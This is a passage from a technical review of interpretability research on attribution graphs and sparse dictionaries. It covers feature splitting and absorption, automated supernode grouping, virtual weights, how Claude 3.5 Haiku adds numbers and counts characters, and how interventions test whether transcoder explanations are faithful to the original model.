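In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting in Gemma Scope SAEs using the first letter of a word, the same kind of property that matters in the acronym prompt. It tests how well the best single feature predicts the letter and how much a second feature helps. The second feature made little difference for N but greatly improved the prediction for L, which suggests that the dictionary has split "starts with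 L" into at least two features. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries.

The individual features may well be meaningful. One could represent "during" after a mention of a war, and another "during" in descriptions of medical treatment. But someone who asks why the model wrote "during" usually wants the general concept. Grouping these features into a supernode restores that concept for one prompt, though it is still not easy to follow across prompts because a different subset of the features may be active each time.

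Feature absorption is a related problem that is harder to notice. A specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, so the general feature doesn't activate in them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activity on "New York" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, *c* for "US city" and *n* for what is specific to New York. A dictionary with one feature for *c* and one for *n* needs both to rebuild the activity. If the New York feature instead has the direction *c* + *n*, it can rebuild the activity by itself, and the "US city" feature can stay off. Both dictionaries rebuild the activity exactly, but the second has a lower penalty because it uses one active feature instead of two. Someone reading the graph would then see no "US city" feature on "New York"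 and might conclude that the model does not represent it as a city.

*A is for Absorption* reports higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. Choosing a width therefore involves a tradeoff, since wider dictionaries also leave less of the model's activity unexplained. The higher absorption in sparser dictionaries may be another reason to train dictionaries to be less sparse than the final graph.

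### Dictionaries with several levels

Ameisen and colleagues think the underlying problem is that these dictionaries put every feature on the same level, while concepts vary in generality. They mention two possible remedies, Matryoshka dictionaries and meta-SAEs, but tested neither on attribution graphs.

A Matryoshka dictionary, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller dictionaries within it. The first thousand features, for example, must rebuild the activity as well as they can on their own, and so must the first ten thousand, and so on up to the full set. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, training minimises

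$$\sum_m \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

plus the usual sparsity penalty.

In the New York example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "US city" but not for "New York". If "US city" is active on "New York", the smallest dictionary misses only *n*, and its squared error is 1. If "US city" is inactive because the New York feature has absorbed it, the smallest dictionary misses both directions, and its squared error is 2. Absorption still lowers the loss by $\lambda$ because one fewer feature is active, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it reduces the total loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

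Nesting protects only concepts general enough to be included in one of the smaller dictionaries. Two narrow features that appear only in the largest dictionary can still absorb or split each other. Nesting may also involve some compromise, as it did in a similar nested SAE that Der and colleagues trained for whole conversation turns.

A meta-SAE is a second sparse autoencoder that finds structure in the first one's dictionary without changing it. It learns to rebuild that dictionary's decoder directions from a few shared parts. For example, it might express the direction of a "during" feature for wars as "say during" plus "war". All features containing "say during" would then form a natural group.

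A meta-SAE probably could not replace supernodes, because it gives each feature the same parts whatever the prompt, while the part that matters varies with the prompt. The "Digital" features belong together in the acronym example because of their first letter, but in a sentence about cameras they might belong with features for electronics.

### Automating the grouping

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges in the graph, but no automated method could produce the range of groups they needed. Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher an hour or two, so others have kept trying to automate the grouping. Their methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to group features.

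*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they behave on related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similarly structured prompts about them. The software records where each feature is most active in these prompts, and fixed rules assign the feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, representing a relationship, or promoting an output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

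The extra prompts can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in Gemma 2 2B is most active on "is", so it could detect that word. On the other prompts it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt, this method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-made version used 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.70 and 0.30. The higher scores don't show that the automated groups are better, because both scores increase as more features are included, regardless of how they are grouped.

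A fairer test is to swap supernodes and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for the original state and activated those for Texas. The model switched to "Austin" for 40 states with the automated groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so even the human condition used automated groups for the original state. On other subjects, the method succeeded in 78% of swaps between fictional characters' books but only 19% of swaps between painters. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the rules by hand on pilot examples and did not test how much the results depend on the exact thresholds.

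Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by their causes and effects. They tested the method on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, though it could also use features. For each neuron, they calculate how much each input token contributes to its activity and how much it contributes to each likely output token. Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles match. If the cosine similarity is *u* for the inputs and *v* for the outputs, the combined similarity is

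$$\frac{2uv}{u + v}$$

with negative values set to zero. For *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get a similarity of zero, in keeping with Ameisen and colleagues' preference for groups whose members act in the same direction.

On a set of questions about state capitals, no pair of neurons within any of the resulting 64 groups had wholly opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10% of pairs under a standard clustering method. The groups' effects also matched their labels. When Arora and colleagues switched off the group labelled "capital city first token", the model's top answer to the Dallas question changed from "Austin" to "Texas". But they chose the number of groups themselves, and the groups were not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a separation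 scale from −1 to 1.

The simplest approach is to give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to group them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) does this with GPT-5 mini. The model first proposes supernodes, or groups of features, for the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups that aren't useful. It also receives the prompt, so it can choose a suitable level of detail. For the Dallas question, it might merge several neighbouring states into one group but keep Texas separate.

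Patel and colleagues compared the automated groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick its one member out of ten features. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 83% for automated groups made from the 100 most influential features. In another, it had to pick out the texts that activate the supernode's features, and it succeeded 82% of the time for both kinds of group. The second result is more informative because the first test favours the automated groups by using feature descriptions, which GPT-5 mini also used to form them.

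On 100 two-step questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues' method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. People also find arithmetic features hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They could correct this by looking at the feature's activity on every two-digit sum, but a language model that sees only a short description cannot. Patel and colleagues also note that their method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections.

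Automation makes it possible to look for interesting graphs without knowing where they are. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts, had a language model rate them, and examined the ten most promising by hand. Two were interesting. In one, the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" leads to "Fork", and features for rivers are active even though the text mentions no water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was representing a river before naming one.

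Graphs can also be compared by shape alone. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Michael J. Kenney that applies motif analysis, a technique from systems biology. The tool counts small patterns of connections and checks which occur more often than expected by chance. One such pattern appears in the pruning example, where P affects the logit both directly and through Q. Because the method doesn't use labels, mislabelled features don't affect its results, but it also can't identify which features represent "Digital" or "Texas".

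## Can explanations of single prompts be turned into general rules?

An attribution graph describes a single run of the model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an "execution trace", a record of which quantities a program computed on one input and what it computed them from. A trace of 36 + 59 can show how a model reached 95. A description of the model's algorithm would also cover 47 + 28 and predict which sums the model gets wrong. The graph can't do this because its attention patterns, error terms and list of active features are specific to one prompt.

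### Virtual weights

One part of the graph stays the same in every text: the direct route from one feature to a later one through the residual stream. Its fixed strength is the virtual weight:

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the later feature's encoder direction $e_t$ with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers before the later feature. Suppose a feature writes (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) at layers 3, 4 and 5, and a feature at layer 6 has encoder direction (0.4, 0.2). The decoder vectors sum to (1.5, 1.5), so the virtual weight is 0.9. Ignoring normalisation, the earlier feature at strength 2 adds 1.8 to the later feature's input by this route, whatever the text is about.

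Ameisen and colleagues hoped that these weights would provide a "connectome", a complete wiring diagram of the replacement model, but they found most of the wiring hard to understand.

### Connections that never matter

All features share the residual stream, so almost every feature has some virtual weight connecting it to every feature in later layers. A dictionary of 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of these weights, many of which are by-products of superposition.

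In the toy model's pentagon, for example, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A later feature that reads one direction therefore also has a weight of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 from each neighbour, even if the two are unrelated. If the later feature is never active at the same time as these neighbours, the weights look like real connections but have no effect.

In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated concepts. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text. Some of these pairs may be active together in rare texts that the sample missed.

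*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) offers more direct evidence. It rewrites a one-layer transformer as virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Faulty features can't be the cause, because the weight connects the input token directly to the output token, without passing through the transcoder features.

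Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem of interference. Olah and colleagues built a toy model in which useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, as they seem to in real models. They say avoiding interference was their main reason for studying single prompts.

### Correcting for co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues try to filter out interference by checking which features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activity, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

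$$V^{ERA}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{s \to t}$$

Weak activations often have unclear meanings, so a second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V^{TWERA}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{s \to t}$$

The fraction is the source's average strength, weighted by the target's strength. Four invented connections show what the correction does:

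| Connection | Virtual weight | Source's weighted average strength | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful excitation | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Interference | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny weight between frequent companions | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Strong inhibition | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the intended result. For the game feature, TWERA kept the connections to another game feature and to one for "Ultimate frisbee", and removed many unrelated ones. The third row shows a fault that Ameisen and colleagues also observed. Many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the ranking partly measures which features appear together instead of how strongly they are connected.

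The problem in the last row is more serious. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so TWERA omits the inhibition. Such connections can be essential. In Turner, Wu and Batson's model, one feature is active on line breaks in computer code. Negative weights from features for other kinds of blank space are among its most useful inputs, because they help keep it from activating in the wrong places.

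Better filters may not be enough. Turner, Wu and Batson measured each weight's effect on the model's output, a more direct test than co-activation. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the rewritten model has 331 million parameters, compared with 2.9 million in the original, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights. In a random sample, 48% of weights improved predictions on average. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore doubt that any filter could leave a small, readable circuit, and suggest looking for better units than the current tokens and features.

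### Merging graphs over many prompts

ERA resembles an average of many attribution graphs, except that it leaves out paths that pass through attention. Merging the graphs themselves would keep them. Anthropic researchers built graphs for 200 varied harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and ranked features by their average influence. They found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused and had strong virtual weights between them.

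Feature splitting makes merging harder. Palit and colleagues also found that, outside the shared core of features, their graphs for the same concept differed from prompt to prompt.

A circuit for a whole task that is small enough for a person to read can also fail to reproduce much of the model's behaviour on that task. This happened with the 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand.

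Some researchers compare the shapes of graphs instead of their features. Palit and colleagues calculated 35 structural statistics for each graph, such as how concentrated influence is in a few nodes, and averaged them over prompts. They used these averages to predict how accurately a simple classifier could detect a concept at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a prediction based on the layer alone. The result is based on only about a hundred cases, from four concepts and 26 layers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's written reasoning, using the structure of each step's graph to look for signs of an error. These patterns hold across prompts and may be useful for spotting failures, but they don't explain how the model does its computation.

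### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues got closer to a general rule by choosing a very narrow task. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. In the attribution graph, some features respond to the last digit of each number ("_6" and "_9"), some to the exact number, and others to its approximate size ("~30" and "~59"). From there the computation follows separate paths:

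- On the last-digit path, a feature for "_6 + _9" activates one for sums ending in 5.
- On two paths of lower precision, features for the approximate sizes lead to a feature for sums near 92.

The two results are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. Together they activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers correctly.

To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of selected features' activity. Reversing "_6" suppressed the last-digit path but left the features for "near 92" mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 98 could suggest that the model added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same reasoning reversing "_9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and it gave 91. Reversing the approximate-size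 features disrupted the low-precision paths but did not affect the last-digit path.

### Why the model needs lookup tables

Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "_6 + _9" lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised table of sums. No single feature can get from the two numbers to a feature for their sum in one step.

A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the first number, $x$, and the second, $y$:

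$$h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$$

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If both inputs on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also activate on a sum of 4 or 6.

A feature for one combination of digits avoids this problem. If a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 each contribute 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature activates only when both conditions hold. A later feature for "ends in 5" can combine the outputs of "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar features. The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons, so the intermediate step is not just an artifact of the dictionary.

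### All 10,000 sums

A graph for one addition problem can't show whether Haiku adds other numbers in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a 100 × 100 grid. A feature for one number appears as a stripe, a feature for one sum as a diagonal, and a feature for last digits as a regular pattern of dots. For these prompts, the plot describes the feature completely.

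They then looked only at virtual weights between features active on at least ten of the sums. Most of these connections made sense. Features for individual numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features, and these combine into more precise sum features. Lookup-table features also promote suitable answers directly. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and Ameisen and colleagues add the connections between the heuristics, which together form a graph.

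This rule is general in that it covers every sum in the range, and parts of it apply beyond those sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" feature active when Haiku was working out the years of citations and filling in spreadsheet values. However, the connections the rule describes are those of the replacement model, and the interventions tested individual prompts, not the whole diagram.

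The grids also exposed mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. Besides mislabelling the "_6 + _9" feature at first, Ameisen and colleagues had trouble distinguishing low-precision features of different scales. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers because those numbers were common in the text sample. No such grid can cover every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes in refusal features would be much harder to notice.

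### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, approached the same task without a dictionary. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and asked what shape the models' representations of numbers form. Their answer is a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

$$h(a) = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\big]^T$$

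Here $h(a)$ is the residual stream at the number $a$, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 tracks the last digit.

Adding numbers then means adding angles, as on a clock face. On the period-10 circle, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Their sum is 1.5 turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the period-100 circle, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95.

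To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the helix's version of a different number. This raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's real representation of the different number raised it by 8.34, and inserting a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than that summary on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers.

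The two accounts of addition fit together fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. But features for numbers that start with 9 or 95 don't match any of the circles, and some weaker features that look roughly periodic may exist only because the dictionary splits a circle into pieces. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine how the MLPs turn two helices into a third. The lookup-table features might explain that step, though the evidence for them comes from different models.

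### Counting characters

If a model represents numbers along a smooth curve, a list of separate features is an awkward way to describe them. In a study first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much this matters by examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, but it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. In their main example, the line has 42 characters, the limit is 50, and the next word is "aluminum", so the model should start a new line.

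The analysis started from an attribution graph in which features for the position in the line and the width of the previous line together activated features for the distance from the line-width limit. These distance features combined with features for "aluminum" to predict a line break.

Across many texts, the researchers found ten features for the position in the line. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two are active at once. The researchers also averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages form a winding curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions, and the ten features trace it with slight kinks. A curve is an efficient way to represent the counts, because 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions, and a straight line would either put neighbouring counts too close together or require very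 long vectors.

The curve makes the next step much easier to describe. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. A description in terms of features would have to list a separate interaction for every pair of a count feature and a width feature, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The geometric description is also closer to an algorithm, since a single rotation covers every line width.

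One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together. Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by overwriting the count within the six dimensions, which changed whether the model broke the line. They also found that the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes, could interfere with the counting heads. Inserting them into the aluminum text disrupted the line-break prediction even though the line's length stayed the same.

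Gurnee and colleagues still needed the features to find the mechanism. They had first tried training classifiers and patching activity, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial texts with known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the study on open models and reports that automated labels often miss the features' role in counting.

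The geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for quantities they can measure, such as character counts. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word, Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone. They describe their result as "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and call for methods to find such curves automatically.

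## How is an explanation tested against the real model?

To test whether an attribution graph holds for the original model, and not just the local replacement model, researchers change a feature's activity in the original and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. Changing a cross-layer feature correctly takes some care.

### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

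A per-layer feature writes to one MLP output, so researchers can remove it by subtracting its vector there and running the rest of the model. A cross-layer feature writes to many MLP outputs, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that subtracting its vector at each layer as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose the MLP at layer 2 writes one unit of "Copenhagen" to the residual stream, and the MLP at layer 3 responds by writing one more. A cross-layer feature at layer 1 has learned to contribute one unit to each of these outputs. Removing this feature should leave no "Copenhagen".

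| | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtracting the vector at each layer as the model runs | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Constrained patching | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the MLP at layer 3 already writes zero because it has nothing to respond to, so the subtraction there removes too much. Over many layers, this excess can become large.

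Constrained patching avoids this by working out all the changed outputs in advance. Researchers record the MLP outputs $y^\ell$ from a normal run, choose a range of layers, and fix the output of each MLP in that range at

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a\, d^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the feature's normal activation, $d^\ell$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the steering factor. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs run normally and can respond to the change. Attention patterns stay at their original values throughout, as they do in the graph.

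The drawback is that the fixed layers can't respond to the change. If the feature is at layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, the change will affect a feature at layer 3, but the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 will overwrite some or all of that feature's downstream effects. If the range covered the whole model, no MLP could respond and the experiment would test nothing. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups such as "say _A" and "say DA_", which are at layer 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as they extended the range towards layer 13, and to shrink beyond it.

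Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the change. The software changes a feature, recalculates the features that read from the next layer, and repeats this up to the end of the range. The result includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching leaves out, but they come from the transcoder's features rather than the original MLPs. Errors also build up because the software decodes and re-encodes the activity at every step. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a particular connection because the change is more precise.

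### Michael Jordan and basketball

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% probability. The attribution graph has two main paths. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for saying a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for basketball, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit.

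If the two paths are parallel, suppressing the start of one should reduce the "basketball" logit without disabling the other. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Michael Jordan" and "sport" supernodes separately. Each time, the logit changed a lot and the other supernode changed comparatively little. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the Jordan path also had a large effect on the logit, as expected from the graph.

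If the model had derived "sport" from Jordan's name, suppressing "Michael Jordan" would also have weakened "sport", and the two-path account would have been wrong.

### What a successful test shows

Some of the agreement in these experiments is nearly automatic. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. The edge from A to B measures how much of A's output reaches B through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppressing A changes that output by a known amount, and the change travels along the same fixed routes, so B's activation is almost certain to fall. The fall is guaranteed if the range of fixed layers ends where B reads the residual stream. The effect on C and the token is the real test, because it has to pass through the original MLPs.

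On the Jordan prompt, a drop in the basketball features after suppressing "Michael Jordan" would therefore be weak evidence by itself. The limited effect on "sport" is more informative, because the graph could have missed an indirect link between "Michael Jordan" and "sport".

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in setting up the tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. They mostly checked whether other features and the output moved in the predicted direction, and they describe this validation as "very coarse". These experiments don't test the graph's predictions of how much each feature should change.

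Researchers also choose how strongly to change the features. Setting features to zero often does too little to change the model's answer, so researchers multiply them by a negative number instead. Ameisen and colleagues used a factor of −1 for the main acronym tests. For "say _A" this had only a minor effect on the output, and they needed −5 to see a clear one. The "say _A" supernode contains a single feature, compared with six in "say D_", and acts on the output indirectly, through "say DA_".

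They suspect reversal is necessary because features capture only part of the mechanism they belong to. If the "Group" features carry half of what the model represents about the word, setting them to zero removes half the signal, while multiplying them by −1 cancels all of it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) illustrates how much can remain, using GPT-2 features that respond to a particular name when that person is the recipient in a sentence. Removing one such feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen were removed at once.

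Strong interventions are harder to interpret, though. Multiplying a feature by −5 can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and its response there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. It would help to change other features by the same amount and compare the effects. Birardi and Paulo used random features for comparison when they swapped states.

### How often the predictions hold

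Case studies can't show how reliable graphs are in general, so Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. They compared the change in the model's output with three predictors. A feature's influence over all paths predicted the change best, followed by the strength of its direct edge to the output and then by how active it was. Indirect paths in the graph therefore carry information about the original model.

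They then measured how each removal affected later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and observed effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse.

This is good evidence that graphs pick out the connections that matter, but the test is fairly lenient. It ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and a ranking can be right even if every predicted size is wrong. The software also held the MLPs fixed at the removed feature's layer and the next two. Only direct effects could reach features in that range, so the setup guaranteed some of the agreement.

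*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on an image generator, FLUX.1, using per-layer transcoders. Over 86 target features, the predictions agreed with the observed effects about as well as in the language model, though the tests were not identical.

A stricter test compares the entire state of the local replacement model with that of the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the resulting shifts in activity at each later layer. When they changed an upstream feature, which they consider the most realistic kind of disturbance, the shifts one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The smallest error possible at that angle, whatever the length of the shift, is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so nearly all of the difference at that layer is in direction.

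The disagreement grows with each layer. The direction of the shift gets gradually less accurate, and its size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size is wrong because the replacement model freezes its normalisation denominators, whereas the original model rescales the residual stream after the change.

Larger dictionaries rebuild the model's activity more accurately, but they predicted the effects of a change slightly less faithfully in direction and with larger errors in size. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) predicted direction about as well as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Their error was lower than that of CLTs one layer after the change, but in the largest versions it grew slightly faster over later layers.

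Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies. The case studies are a weaker test of the graph, since a supernode can move in the expected direction even if the model's full state differs a lot from the prediction. They conclude that the circuit descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

### Right output, wrong steps

Reconstruction can improve without faithfulness because many mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

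$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse lists finds the correct features, two for each position. But when about 5% of the training data is one repeated list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learns an extra feature for that list. The model doesn't treat the list specially, but the extra feature lets the transcoder rebuild it with one active feature instead of three.

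One such feature writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to each of the first three positions. On the repeated list, this correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.5, the feature by itself gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the model gives (0.5, 1, 1). Someone who trusted the transcoder would conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

Olah suggests comparing the Jacobians of the model and the transcoder as a possible remedy. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Adding a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly inaccurate. In a real model, Olah would not aim for a perfect match, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good dictionary should leave out.

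Olah also argues that a transcoder's computation can differ only to a limited extent from the model's, because the transcoder has to match the model after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same program. This argument is weaker for CLTs, because a feature that reads the residual stream at layer 1 can help produce the output of layer 10 without reading anything computed in between.

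*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this weakness in a hand-built model with two MLPs. The model has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and determines whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The first MLP computes four intermediate values:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
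$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second MLP combines them into the answer:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* and *c* are true and *b* and *d* are false, then *e* and *g* are both 1 and the answer is 1. If *c* and *d* are equal, then *g* and *h* are both 0, so the answer is 0.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs rebuilt both MLPs' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table at the first layer, where four features each activated for one of the four combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph based on this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer directly, although the real model can't produce it without the second MLP. A PLT trained on the same data did find the second step, because its first-layer features can't write to the second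 MLP's output.

The difference comes from the sparsity penalty. When the answer is true, a faithful description needs at least one active feature at each layer, while the shortcut needs only one in total. As with the Copenhagen features, letting one feature write to another layer adds little to the penalty. In the Copenhagen case this removed repeated copies of one concept, but here it removes a separate step of the computation.

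Constrained patching may fail to expose such a shortcut. If researchers suppress one of the lookup features and hold both MLPs fixed, the answer disappears, just as the faulty graph implies. To detect the missing step, they have to change only the intermediate values and let the second MLP respond. Breaking the connection between the two layers should change the answer if the second layer depends on the first, but have little effect if both layers merely build the same feature in parallel.

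The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In GPT-2, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top output came from a CLT's first two layers, while the contribution from PLTs was spread evenly across their layers.

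They also compared explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The PLT graph includes a group of general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The CLT graph has no such group and mostly connects the output to features for individual tokens, as if the model had memorised the passage.

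One possible reply is that a lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impractical for the enormous variety of ordinary text. Another is that a CLT would also concentrate features in early layers if it correctly merged features that persist or that several layers build together. A third is that nobody knows the true mechanism for the licence, so the CLT could be right about memorisation. However, the steering results make it hard to dismiss the verb features, because they show that those features affect the real model's prediction on this passage.

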